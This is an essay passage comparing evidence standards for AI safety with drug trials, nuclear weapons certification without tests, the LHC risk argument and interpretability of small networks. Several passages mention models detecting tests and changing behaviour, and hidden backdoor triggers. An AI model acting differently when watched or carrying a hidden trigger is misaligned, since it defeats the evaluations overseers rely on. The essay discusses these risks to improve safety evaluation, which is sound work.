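Regulators know that trials are too small to reveal every harm. An international guideline that the FDA issued in 1995 covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to have taken such a drug before approval, but only 100 of them for a full year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular harm, that harm could still affect up to 3% of patients within a year, by the rule of three.

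Companies therefore have to keep collecting evidence after approval. In the United States they must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report reactions too. The FDA can also require further studies. If a problem emerges, the agency can change the label, restrict the drug's use or take it off the market.

This system can be slow. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, later ran another randomised trial to see whether the drug also prevented growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it. Individual reports are good at revealing unusual injuries, but a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller, so it took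 a randomised trial to settle whether Vioxx raised the risk.

Approving a drug on the evidence available at the time would be reckless if nobody looked for harms afterwards. A developer that cites drug approval as a precedent for releasing an unexplained model should therefore expect to monitor the model for harms after release. Some AI laws already require reports of serious incidents.

### CAST

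In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. These beats start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and survivors who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats well, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a test of that expectation. Investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and recorded the heartbeat with a portable monitor. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only those patients were randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo for the main comparison, so the drugs had already had the expected effect on the heartbeat in everyone whose survival the investigators compared.

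The investigators stopped testing encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final results, which covered an average of ten months. By cause, the deaths were as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
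| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for these signs would have had no reason to stop treatment. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. They then tested the third drug, moricizine, and stopped that trial too. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

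Doctors were right that the extra beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them, but suppressing the beats did not remove the danger. The FDA calls this kind of substitute measure a surrogate endpoint and wants evidence that a drug's effect on it predicts a benefit patients would notice. The deception detector described earlier is also a surrogate, because it could flag fewer answers even if the model were still giving as many deceptive ones.

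A complete account of how the drugs affected the heart would presumably have included whatever killed these patients. CAST therefore illustrates the danger of acting on partial knowledge of a mechanism, and AI developers have only partial knowledge of how their models work.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish that one thing causes another, medical scientists need evidence both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism connects them and could explain the correlation. A correlation may be due to chance or a hidden common cause, and a mechanism may be outweighed by another that works against it.

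An experiment by Leonard Leibovici shows the appeal of this thesis. He took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and randomly divided them into two groups. In 2000, someone said a prayer for one of the groups. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and the differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concludes that prayer can change the past, because there is no plausible mechanism by which it could.

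The main objection is that doctors have often had good reason to accept a cause without knowing the mechanism. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The share of mothers who died there fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848. Scientists had not yet shown that germs cause such infections, and many doctors rejected Semmelweis's explanation. If the thesis is right, they may have been entitled to wait for a better explanation, even though women were dying in the meantime.

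Defenders reply that scientists need evidence that some mechanism exists but need not know its details. A large effect in a well-run study may itself be such evidence. This answers the objection but makes the thesis much less demanding. If a good trial can provide both kinds of evidence, regulators have no general reason to ask for a separate account of the mechanism. This weaker thesis is close to the FDA's practice of asking for stronger results when there is less reason to expect a drug to work.

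### The five questions

1. What do people know about the system? They know what a drug contains and how it affected patients on average in trials. For most new drugs, they also know the molecule it acts on.
2. What remains unknown? Pharmacologists often cannot trace the steps from that molecule to the patient's recovery. Doctors may not know who will respond, and rare or slow harms may not have appeared yet.
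3. What evidence fills the gap? Randomised trials fill most of it before approval. Reports from doctors and patients, along with further studies, add to this later.
4. How far does the conclusion reach beyond the tested conditions? It covers similar patients who take a similar dose for the same illness. Companies need extra evidence to extend it to a new dose or age group.
5. How do people find errors and correct them? Regulators can change a label or withdraw a drug, and a patient can usually stop taking it. It took five years to discover enough about Vioxx, however, and withdrawal could not undo the heart attacks.

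### From drugs to black-box diagnosis

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should judge opaque diagnostic AI much as they judge drugs, by testing how well it works. He contrasted medicine with structural engineering, in which experts know most of the relevant causes and can calculate what a bridge will bear. Medical theories are less reliable. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong.

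If a system that doctors can understand misses diseases that a black box would catch, patients are harmed. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) uses the same phrase to argue against the case for black boxes.

London did not think good test scores were enough. He wanted regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks it had been validated for. He wanted developers to test it on several datasets, and then in trials that compared it with existing care and measured patients' health. After release, they should keep checking its accuracy as medical practice changes.

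London and his critics draw different lessons from a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals had been sending those with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment was saving them. The predictions were accurate for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used them to decide who could go home would have endangered people with asthma. The researchers instead chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London concluded that people should use a system only for the question they have tested it on. But the researchers had noticed the problem because the same pattern appeared as a readable rule in a simpler model trained on the same data, so being able to read a model can help people discover which question they have actually tested.

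Hatherley and colleagues object that accurate diagnoses do not automatically make patients healthier. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand or misread its output, so a slightly less accurate system that they can interpret may do more good. They also question whether developers have to give up accuracy to get interpretability. The trials London asked for would partly answer the first objection, since they would measure what happens to patients when doctors use the system.

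Adding an explanation to a black box after the fact may not solve the problem. Hatherley and colleagues point out that such explanations only approximate what the system computes and may leave out a great deal. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. A trial could test whether they do for a given tool by comparing doctors who see the explanations with doctors who do not.

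### From diagnosis to general models

A general-purpose language model is a harder case than a diagnostic system, partly because it may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. A drug cannot do this, although patients often know that they are in a trial, which is why investigators use placebos. Randomisation cannot fix the problem, because the model can detect the test in both groups. Developers can build tests from real requests, or randomly assign different safeguards to real users and compare the results. The second method leaves no artificial test to detect, but it exposes users to any failures, so it is suitable only for harms that people can tolerate and reverse.

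Drugs also have narrower uses than language models. A drug's label names an illness and a group of patients, while people may ask the same model for legal advice, computer code or help with a family quarrel. The contrast isn't absolute, because doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. A developer could follow London and allow only the uses it has tested, such as coding. It would then have evidence for those uses, but would give up much of what makes a general model valuable.

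A model's closest equivalent to a dose is how long it works unsupervised, how many copies run and which tools they can use. Customers may expand all of these after testing ends. The FDA can sometimes accept old trials for a new dose because pharmacologists can measure how the drug moves through the body. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model that was safe for ten minutes with a calculator will be safe for a week with a company's passwords. Until someone does, developers can limit a model's permissions and run new tests before expanding them.

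Patients who take a drug after its approval also resemble the trial patients more closely than a model's future tasks resemble its test tasks. Human bodies change slowly, whereas people find new uses for a model within weeks, and some deliberately search for requests that defeat its safeguards. The difference is one of degree, since doctors often treat people who are older or sicker than those in the trials. Developers can narrow the gap by drawing new test tasks from actual use, but the tests will always lag behind the newest uses.

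In other respects, AI developers are better placed than drug companies. A developer can run three million short tests on a model, while three million trials would be infeasible for nearly any drug. The developer can also give the same model the same request with and without a safeguard and observe both outcomes, Y₁ and Y₀, whereas a doctor sees only one of them.

These advantages still do not provide the independent tests that the rule of three requires. A rare reaction to a drug usually affects a few people at a time because patients differ, but copies of a model share the same weights. A hidden trigger, like the year in the secure-code experiment, can therefore cause the same failure in all of them at once.

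## Nuclear weapons certified without test explosions

American weapons scientists used to explode nuclear weapons to see whether they worked, much as a drug company tries its product on patients before selling it. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the total at 1,030 nuclear tests. Since the United States stopped testing in 1992, its scientists have had to judge without test explosions whether the remaining weapons would work. They rely on the physics standard, using well-tested laws and estimates of error to predict what would happen.

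### What replaced the tests

In 1993, Congress and the president directed the Department of Energy to preserve the country's expertise in nuclear weapons. Its scientists now use computer programs to solve equations from physical theory that describe how matter behaves at extreme temperatures and pressures. They check parts of the calculation with experiments on components and materials that don't cause a nuclear explosion. Their only measurements of complete weapons exploding come from records of past tests.

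Each year, according to a 2009 National Research Council review, the directors of the three US national weapons laboratories write to the Secretary of Energy with their opinion on whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective. They must also say whether the country needs to resume testing to be sure. This gives the people who know the weapons best a regular chance to report that the evidence is no longer good enough.

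Scientists may one day have to resume test explosions, because the weapons change as materials age and engineers replace parts. Officials have warned that many small changes could add up until a warhead no longer closely resembles the tested design.

In 2025, President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) reports that some people took this to mean explosions and others missiles. According to *Experts* (Losey, 2025), specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could then catch up on nuclear knowledge. In September 2026, the NNSA, the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, announced an underground experiment in Nevada that used only chemical explosives (NNSA, 2026).

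### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001, the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, described it in 2005 as a formal framework for certifying weapons without tests. GAO, Congress's auditor, was less satisfied with how the method was introduced, and said in the title of *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that the agency needed to refine it and manage it more effectively.

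QMU extends the idea of a safety margin, which engineers use when they build a bridge to carry more than its heaviest expected load. Scientists list the steps that must go right for a weapon to work. For each step, they choose a quantity they can measure or calculate, then estimate the value it will reach and the threshold below which the step will fail.

The margin, M, is the distance between the estimated value and the estimated threshold. The uncertainty, U, is the amount by which the value might fall short of its estimate, plus the amount by which the threshold might exceed its estimate. Confidence requires M/U to be above 1.

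Suppose scientists estimate that a component needs at least 100 units of energy to work and will receive 130. It could receive up to 15 units less than estimated, and it could need up to 5 units more. The margin (M) is then 30 and the uncertainty (U) is 20, so M/U is 1.5. Even in the worst case the scientists allow for, the component receives 115 units and needs 105.

Now suppose that an effect nobody has recognised takes away 40 units. The component receives about 90 and fails. Scientists who don't know about the effect will still calculate a ratio of 1.5, because U includes only the errors that someone has thought to look for. They could halve U by measuring everything else more precisely, which would double the ratio to 3, but the component would still fail.

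Even without surprises, the ratio means little until scientists agree on what U stands for. The National Research Council found that the laboratories had no common definition. Suppose the gap between the value and the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 30. If a U of 20 represents one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, the component has about a 7% chance of failing. If it represents two, the chance is about 0.1%. The laboratories wanted a ratio well above 1.

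The Council also distinguished two situations that both produce a 90% chance of success. In one, manufacturing varies and 10% of devices fail. In the other, all the devices are alike, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material, so there is a 10% chance that every device will fail. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first situation but leaves it at 90% in the second. Copies of an AI model are like the devices in the second situation because they share the same weights.

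### What the National Academies review found

Officials wanted to build a new warhead and certify it without a test explosion, so Congress asked the National Academies whether quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) could support such a decision. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the review's chapter on the method, calls QMU "sound and valuable". The committee, which had access to classified material, thought QMU helped scientists organise their evidence and decide what to study next, but concluded that it could not certify a warhead on its own.

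Its main criticisms concerned U. The laboratories had concentrated on varying the inputs to their programs to see how much the outputs changed. This measures the effect of imprecise inputs but assumes that the program is otherwise right. The simulations treated some physical processes crudely and left out others, including some that scientists knew might be important. There might also be processes that nobody had recognised. The committee also found the list of critical steps incomplete.

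The simulations used four adjustable numbers, which the laboratories called knobs, in place of physics that scientists did not understand in detail. Together, these missing pieces of physics were the largest gap in scientific knowledge of a nuclear explosion. Scientists set the knobs so that the simulations matched important features of old tests, much as the economic forecasters Lucas described corrected their equations by the average recent error. Once someone has tuned a simulation to match a test, the match is weak evidence that the simulation can predict how a different weapon will behave.

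The committee held that only comparison with experiments can show how far a model is from reality. The laboratories had a large archive of tests, but designers had rarely tested weapons close to the point of failure, where M and U matter most. Even a good match with past experiments does not establish how accurate the model will be for a new case, so experts have to judge whether that case is similar enough to the old ones. That judgement depends on experience, and the committee warned that the number of experienced designers would fall unless the laboratories kept training and employing them.

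In considering the new warhead, the National Research Council concluded that laboratories could in principle certify a design without a test if it was sufficiently "close" to designs they had tested, and advised them to find ways to quantify closeness. By then Congress had refused to fund the project. The Council also reported that a senior manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, described uncertainty quantification as a goal, not yet a reality. In 2009, the best-known practical example of the physics standard still depended heavily on tuning and expert judgement.

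### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. Its planners had expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Castle Bravo remains the largest nuclear explosion the United States has produced.

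The standard explanation is that the designers expected a reaction involving lithium-7, one form of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, to contribute very little energy, but it added a great deal. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (*Probing the Improbable*, 2008) treat this as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the relevant theory but applied it to too few reactions. The National Security Archive cautions that the full reasons for the miscalculation remain classified.

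If the standard explanation is right, the designers were in the same position as the scientists with the invented component. The laws of nuclear physics applied to lithium-7, but the designers' calculation left out its contribution, so they could have measured every other reaction perfectly and still predicted far too small an explosion.

Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. On Rongelap, many people mistook the falling powder for snow and played in it. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September.

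In the official history *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even if the explosion had been as small as planned, so the many accounts that blame its unexpected size are mostly wrong. A test of about 7 megatons later in the same series produced a high-altitude cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. The designers had also placed the bomb on a reef, where they could take detailed measurements, and the explosion threw up solid debris that fell back to earth quickly. The fallout forecast failed too, because planners did not allow the predicted danger zone to include inhabited islands.

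The size of the explosion was not a complete surprise either. Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent the scientific commanders an upper limit, which they did not expect the bomb to reach but thought safety planners should allow for. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the actual size, 15 megatons, was within that limit. The planners based precautions for equipment on the most likely size and those for people on the upper limit. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed an even higher limit when deciding how far away to keep aircraft, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths. The two worked for institutions with an interest in the test's reputation, but they cite a message written before anyone could know the result.

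A large safety margin for unknowns can therefore protect people from a process that nobody has modelled. The margin protected the aircraft crews from the blast but didn't protect the islanders from the fallout, because the planners had made a separate mistake about where it would go.

### The collider argument

Physicists faced a different prediction problem when they built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at higher energies than any before it. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth, and nobody could run a trial to find out.

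Physicists' main answer was that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth and the Sun, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates that the Earth has received 6 × 10²² of these higher-energy collisions in four billion years. The LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in ten years, so the Earth has survived the equivalent of about 600,000 ten-year runs. By the rule of three, the chance that one run destroys it is below about 1 in 200,000. The Sun has survived the equivalent of about seven billion runs, which lowers the bound to around 1 in 2.4 billion.

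These bounds assume that the Earth's survival is unbiased evidence and that natural collisions are like artificial ones. The first assumption may fail because nobody could be alive to record the Earth's destruction, so people would observe a surviving Earth even if most such planets had been destroyed. The second may fail because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, whereas one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay.

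In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the second problem in three steps. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have stopped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays, with visible results. If it were both stable and uncharged, those produced by cosmic rays should have destroyed certain very dense stars, which can trap even fast black holes. Astronomers still see those stars. Each step covers the possibility that the previous one is wrong, so the argument is much stronger than any single step.

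CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, changed the basis of its official safety case. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, CERN's 2003 report relied on evaporation, while its 2008 report relied on cosmic rays, and a CERN committee called the result "proof". The new argument used better evidence, but CERN had already reached the same conclusion from weaker evidence. The 2008 report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, also states that its comparison with cosmic rays assumes special relativity, which physicists have tested so thoroughly that this is about as safe as an assumption can be.

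Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That is far lower than the chance of picking one particular atom at random from a person's body, and far lower than the chance of a mistake in the argument.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues start from the observation that a calculated risk applies only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

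P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. A safety report can estimate P(X|A), but the public needs to know P(X).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and that even then the disaster would have only one chance in a thousand of happening. The total is

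P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰ in place of one in a billion, the total would barely change.

One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals give theirs. They also examine the safety argument for an earlier American collider, which put one risk at no more than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the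 argument ignored the problem of surviving observers. After correcting it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Their discovery supports a high value for P(not A), but gives no reason to think that disaster is likely when an argument fails.

Ord and colleagues concede that P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate. For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%. They considered it too bold to assume this without further argument. A defender of the LHC could answer that a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger, and that stable black holes were speculative to begin with. Ord and colleagues say something similar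 about dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove harmless but which has no plausible way of destroying the world. Much of the disagreement is about how plausible the feared mechanism is before any safety argument is considered.

Their reasoning also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should trust the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million. The average is still about one in ten million.

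Breaking the argument into parts makes it easier to see where a flaw is likely. Ord and colleagues separate the theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because scientists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the model failed. If the theory, model and calculation have, say, a 99.99%, 99% and 99.9% chance of being sound, the argument has about a 1.1% chance of being flawed. Nearly all of that risk comes from the model, so improving the theory would hardly help.

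The same arithmetic applies to a good QMU result. If U represents two standard deviations, the hypothetical component has a 0.1% chance of failing, provided the scientists have missed nothing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they have missed something important, in which case the component has a 40% chance of failing. Its overall chance of failing is then about 2.1%. More precise measurements of the known effects could lower this by at most 0.1 percentage points.

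Using more than one independent argument greatly reduces the chance that a hidden flaw undermines the conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. This calculation fails if both rely on the same data or mistaken assumption, so Ord and colleagues recommend having different people repeat the work and a "red team" try to prove the danger real.

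### The five questions

1. What do people know about the system? Weapons scientists know the basic laws well, can measure many components directly and have records of more than a thousand explosions.
2. What remains unknown? They do not fully understand some stages of the explosion, and they cannot list the effects that nobody has recognised. Ageing may also produce new ones.
3. What evidence fills the gap? They use simulations, experiments without a nuclear explosion and old test data. Designers judge how well all this applies to a particular weapon.
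4. How far does the conclusion reach beyond the tested conditions? It extends to modest changes in designs that scientists have tested. For a very different design, the tuned parts of the simulation might no longer hold.
5. How do people find errors and correct them? Engineers inspect weapons and replace faulty parts, and the directors review the evidence every year. But nobody uses the weapons, so ordinary experience never reveals whether a complete one works.

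### What the physics standard needs

The physics standard works only if the laws it relies on are stable. Atomic nuclei do not react differently when a government changes its policy, so weapons scientists avoid the problem Lucas found in economics, where people change their behavior in response to policy. A neural network's arithmetic is just as stable once training ends, but researchers have so far proved general laws of network behavior only for very small networks.

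People also need a complete list of the processes that matter, or good reason to think that anything missing has only a small effect. The list was incomplete for Castle Bravo, and the National Academies review found the same weakness in QMU. AI developers have the same problem while part of a model remains unexplained.

The errors must be measured against a definite threshold. An engineer can say how much energy a component needs, but there is no agreed scale for deciding when a model is too deceptive to release. Without one, a developer cannot calculate M and has nothing to compare U with, however precise U is.

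Finally, people need data to check the predictions against, preferably from near the point of failure. AI developers can get close to that point by pushing a model towards bad behaviour in tests. But they cannot safely give it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, and it may recognise a simulated one.

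## Small neural networks explained almost completely

Researchers have worked out most of the computation in a few very small neural networks and checked their account against the networks' internal numbers. These are the AI cases closest to the physics standard. Researchers cannot yet predict a large language model's behaviour from its weights.

The best-known of these networks does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that adds whole numbers from 0 to 112 and goes back to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network is a transformer, the design behind language models, but has only one layer and a little over 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums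 and tested it on the rest.

### Addition by rotation

Adding 3 on a clock face means turning the hour hand forward three hours. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does something similar in four steps.

1. It gives each input number a position on a circle. For the number a, it computes cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
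2. It combines the positions of a and b into a position for their sum, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). The right answer gets 1, the highest possible score, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. It adds up the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and picks the answer with the highest total.

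With only one frequency, the correct answer would score barely higher than some wrong answers. For 100 + 20, frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 7, a score of 1 and gives 15 a score of 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4, because the other four add little to its score.

### Checking the explanation

If this account is right, the network's scores should be a sum of five waves. The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 sums, or about 1.4 million numbers. Nanda and colleagues fitted a formula with one adjustable number per wave, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in those scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error, which was already tiny, fell to about a fifth of its original value. The part of the scores that the formula left out was apparently making the network's answers slightly worse.

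The researchers also removed parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the error by 3% and changed no answers. The other 79 neurons fit less well, which is one reason to call the explanation almost complete rather than complete.

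The explanation also revealed learning that the test results didn't show. Networks learning this task first memorise the training sums and do badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, they suddenly get nearly everything right. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been forming since about pass 1,400. But they knew which frequencies to track only because they had studied the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

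### Clocks and pizzas

Small changes to a network may lead it to add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. In others, the researchers fixed the attention at a constant value, which makes it harder for the network to multiply two inputs together, a step that the addition method Nanda described requires.

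Zhong and colleagues called Nanda's method the Clock and proposed that the second group used a different method, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, the point midway between 5 and 9 lies towards 7, and the point midway between 12 and 2 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each line through the centre corresponds to one answer, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

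The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. If a network uses the Pizza method, its errors should therefore depend on the difference between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues cut a supposed Pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at the predicted differences. With three circles, its accuracy rose back to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

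In these cut-down networks, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. An explanation can evidently get an important step wrong and still fit most of the data.

Even the Clock is now in doubt. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks released by Zhong and colleagues. Treating all neurons that share a frequency as one group, they found the same disc of midpoints in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza one. They concluded that both designs use the same method and that the Clock does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single method for both.

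This dispute is about step 2, how the network combines the two positions. Both sides agree about the circles and frequencies. Deleting a frequency cannot settle the dispute, because both accounts predict that this will hurt the network's performance. Nearly three years after Nanda's explanation, researchers were still arguing about a central step in one of the simplest and most studied networks in the field.

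Sometimes a network looks messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing multiplication with tools suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. Describing each number by its exponent revealed a few clear frequencies in the network.

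### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation of a network should also reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers. Each took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time.

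Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it.

They then wrote programs that take a network's weights and compute a number b, along with proofs that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Two such proofs require no understanding of the network. One runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and gets the exact accuracy. The other computes nothing and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%. An explanation of how the network works can give a bound above 0% with less computation than running every input.

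| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs every input) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths, and the unimportance of the order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The above, and the way attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof saves work because a network that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on mixtures of them. The third saves more by treating all much smaller numbers as one group and assuming the worst case for that group.

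The networks' accuracy did not depend on which proof Gross and colleagues used, so the drop in the guarantee from 99.92% to 70.2% measures what the shorter proofs fail to capture. In one comparison, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% when they stopped using the knowledge that some parts of the network barely vary, although the proof required about the same amount of computation. Guarantees were also tighter for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple explanation.

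Testing a network on every possible input is feasible when the input is four small numbers, but not when it is language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 1,000 fragments long. Only a proof that uses the network's structure could cover them all.

Later studies used this method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it because a tight bound requires an accurate explanation and a short proof requires a simple one. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Using their explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate, while earlier explanations by others gave no useful guarantee. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues used similar methods that year on the neurons in modular-addition networks, which are harder to analyze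 because they do more than multiply and add.

A proof also requires an exact statement of what the network should do. This statement is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers. But nobody has written an equally exact definition of an honest answer or a safe piece of code, so even a perfect explanation of a language model would not by itself prove that the model is safe.

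### The errors that nobody can explain

Gross and colleagues had the most trouble with the part of the network in which they could find no pattern. To explain the network, they replaced several tables of weights with simpler versions, each slightly wrong. The combined error was small in the real network, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination, which was many times larger. This made the guarantee in one proof useless.

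Suppose a correct answer leads its nearest rival by 1 point, and 10,000 unexplained effects each change the lead by 0.001. If they all reduce the lead, they lower it by 10 points and reverse the answer. If their directions are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.1. The answer then almost certainly stays the same, but someone who knows only the size of each effect cannot prove it.

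The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, is trying to replace such proofs with estimates. In 2022, its founder, Paul Christiano, and two colleagues suggested treating quantities as independent unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In the example, the estimate would start at about 0.1 and rise if researchers found a structure that aligned the effects.

By late 2025 the centre was working towards a specific test of this idea, which was whether an estimate calculated from a network's weights is at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. In 2026 it released a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights as targets. If such methods worked for large models, they could help with failures too rare for tests to find. But the assumption that small effects are independent is least reliable where safety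 matters most, because a hidden trigger is the kind of structure that makes many of them push the same way.

### The five questions

1. What do people know about the system? They have formulas that reproduce most of a small network's computation.
2. What remains unknown? They cannot explain the small deviations from those formulas. For modular addition, they also disagree about how the network combines its inputs.
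3. What evidence fills the gap? They can run the network on every possible input.
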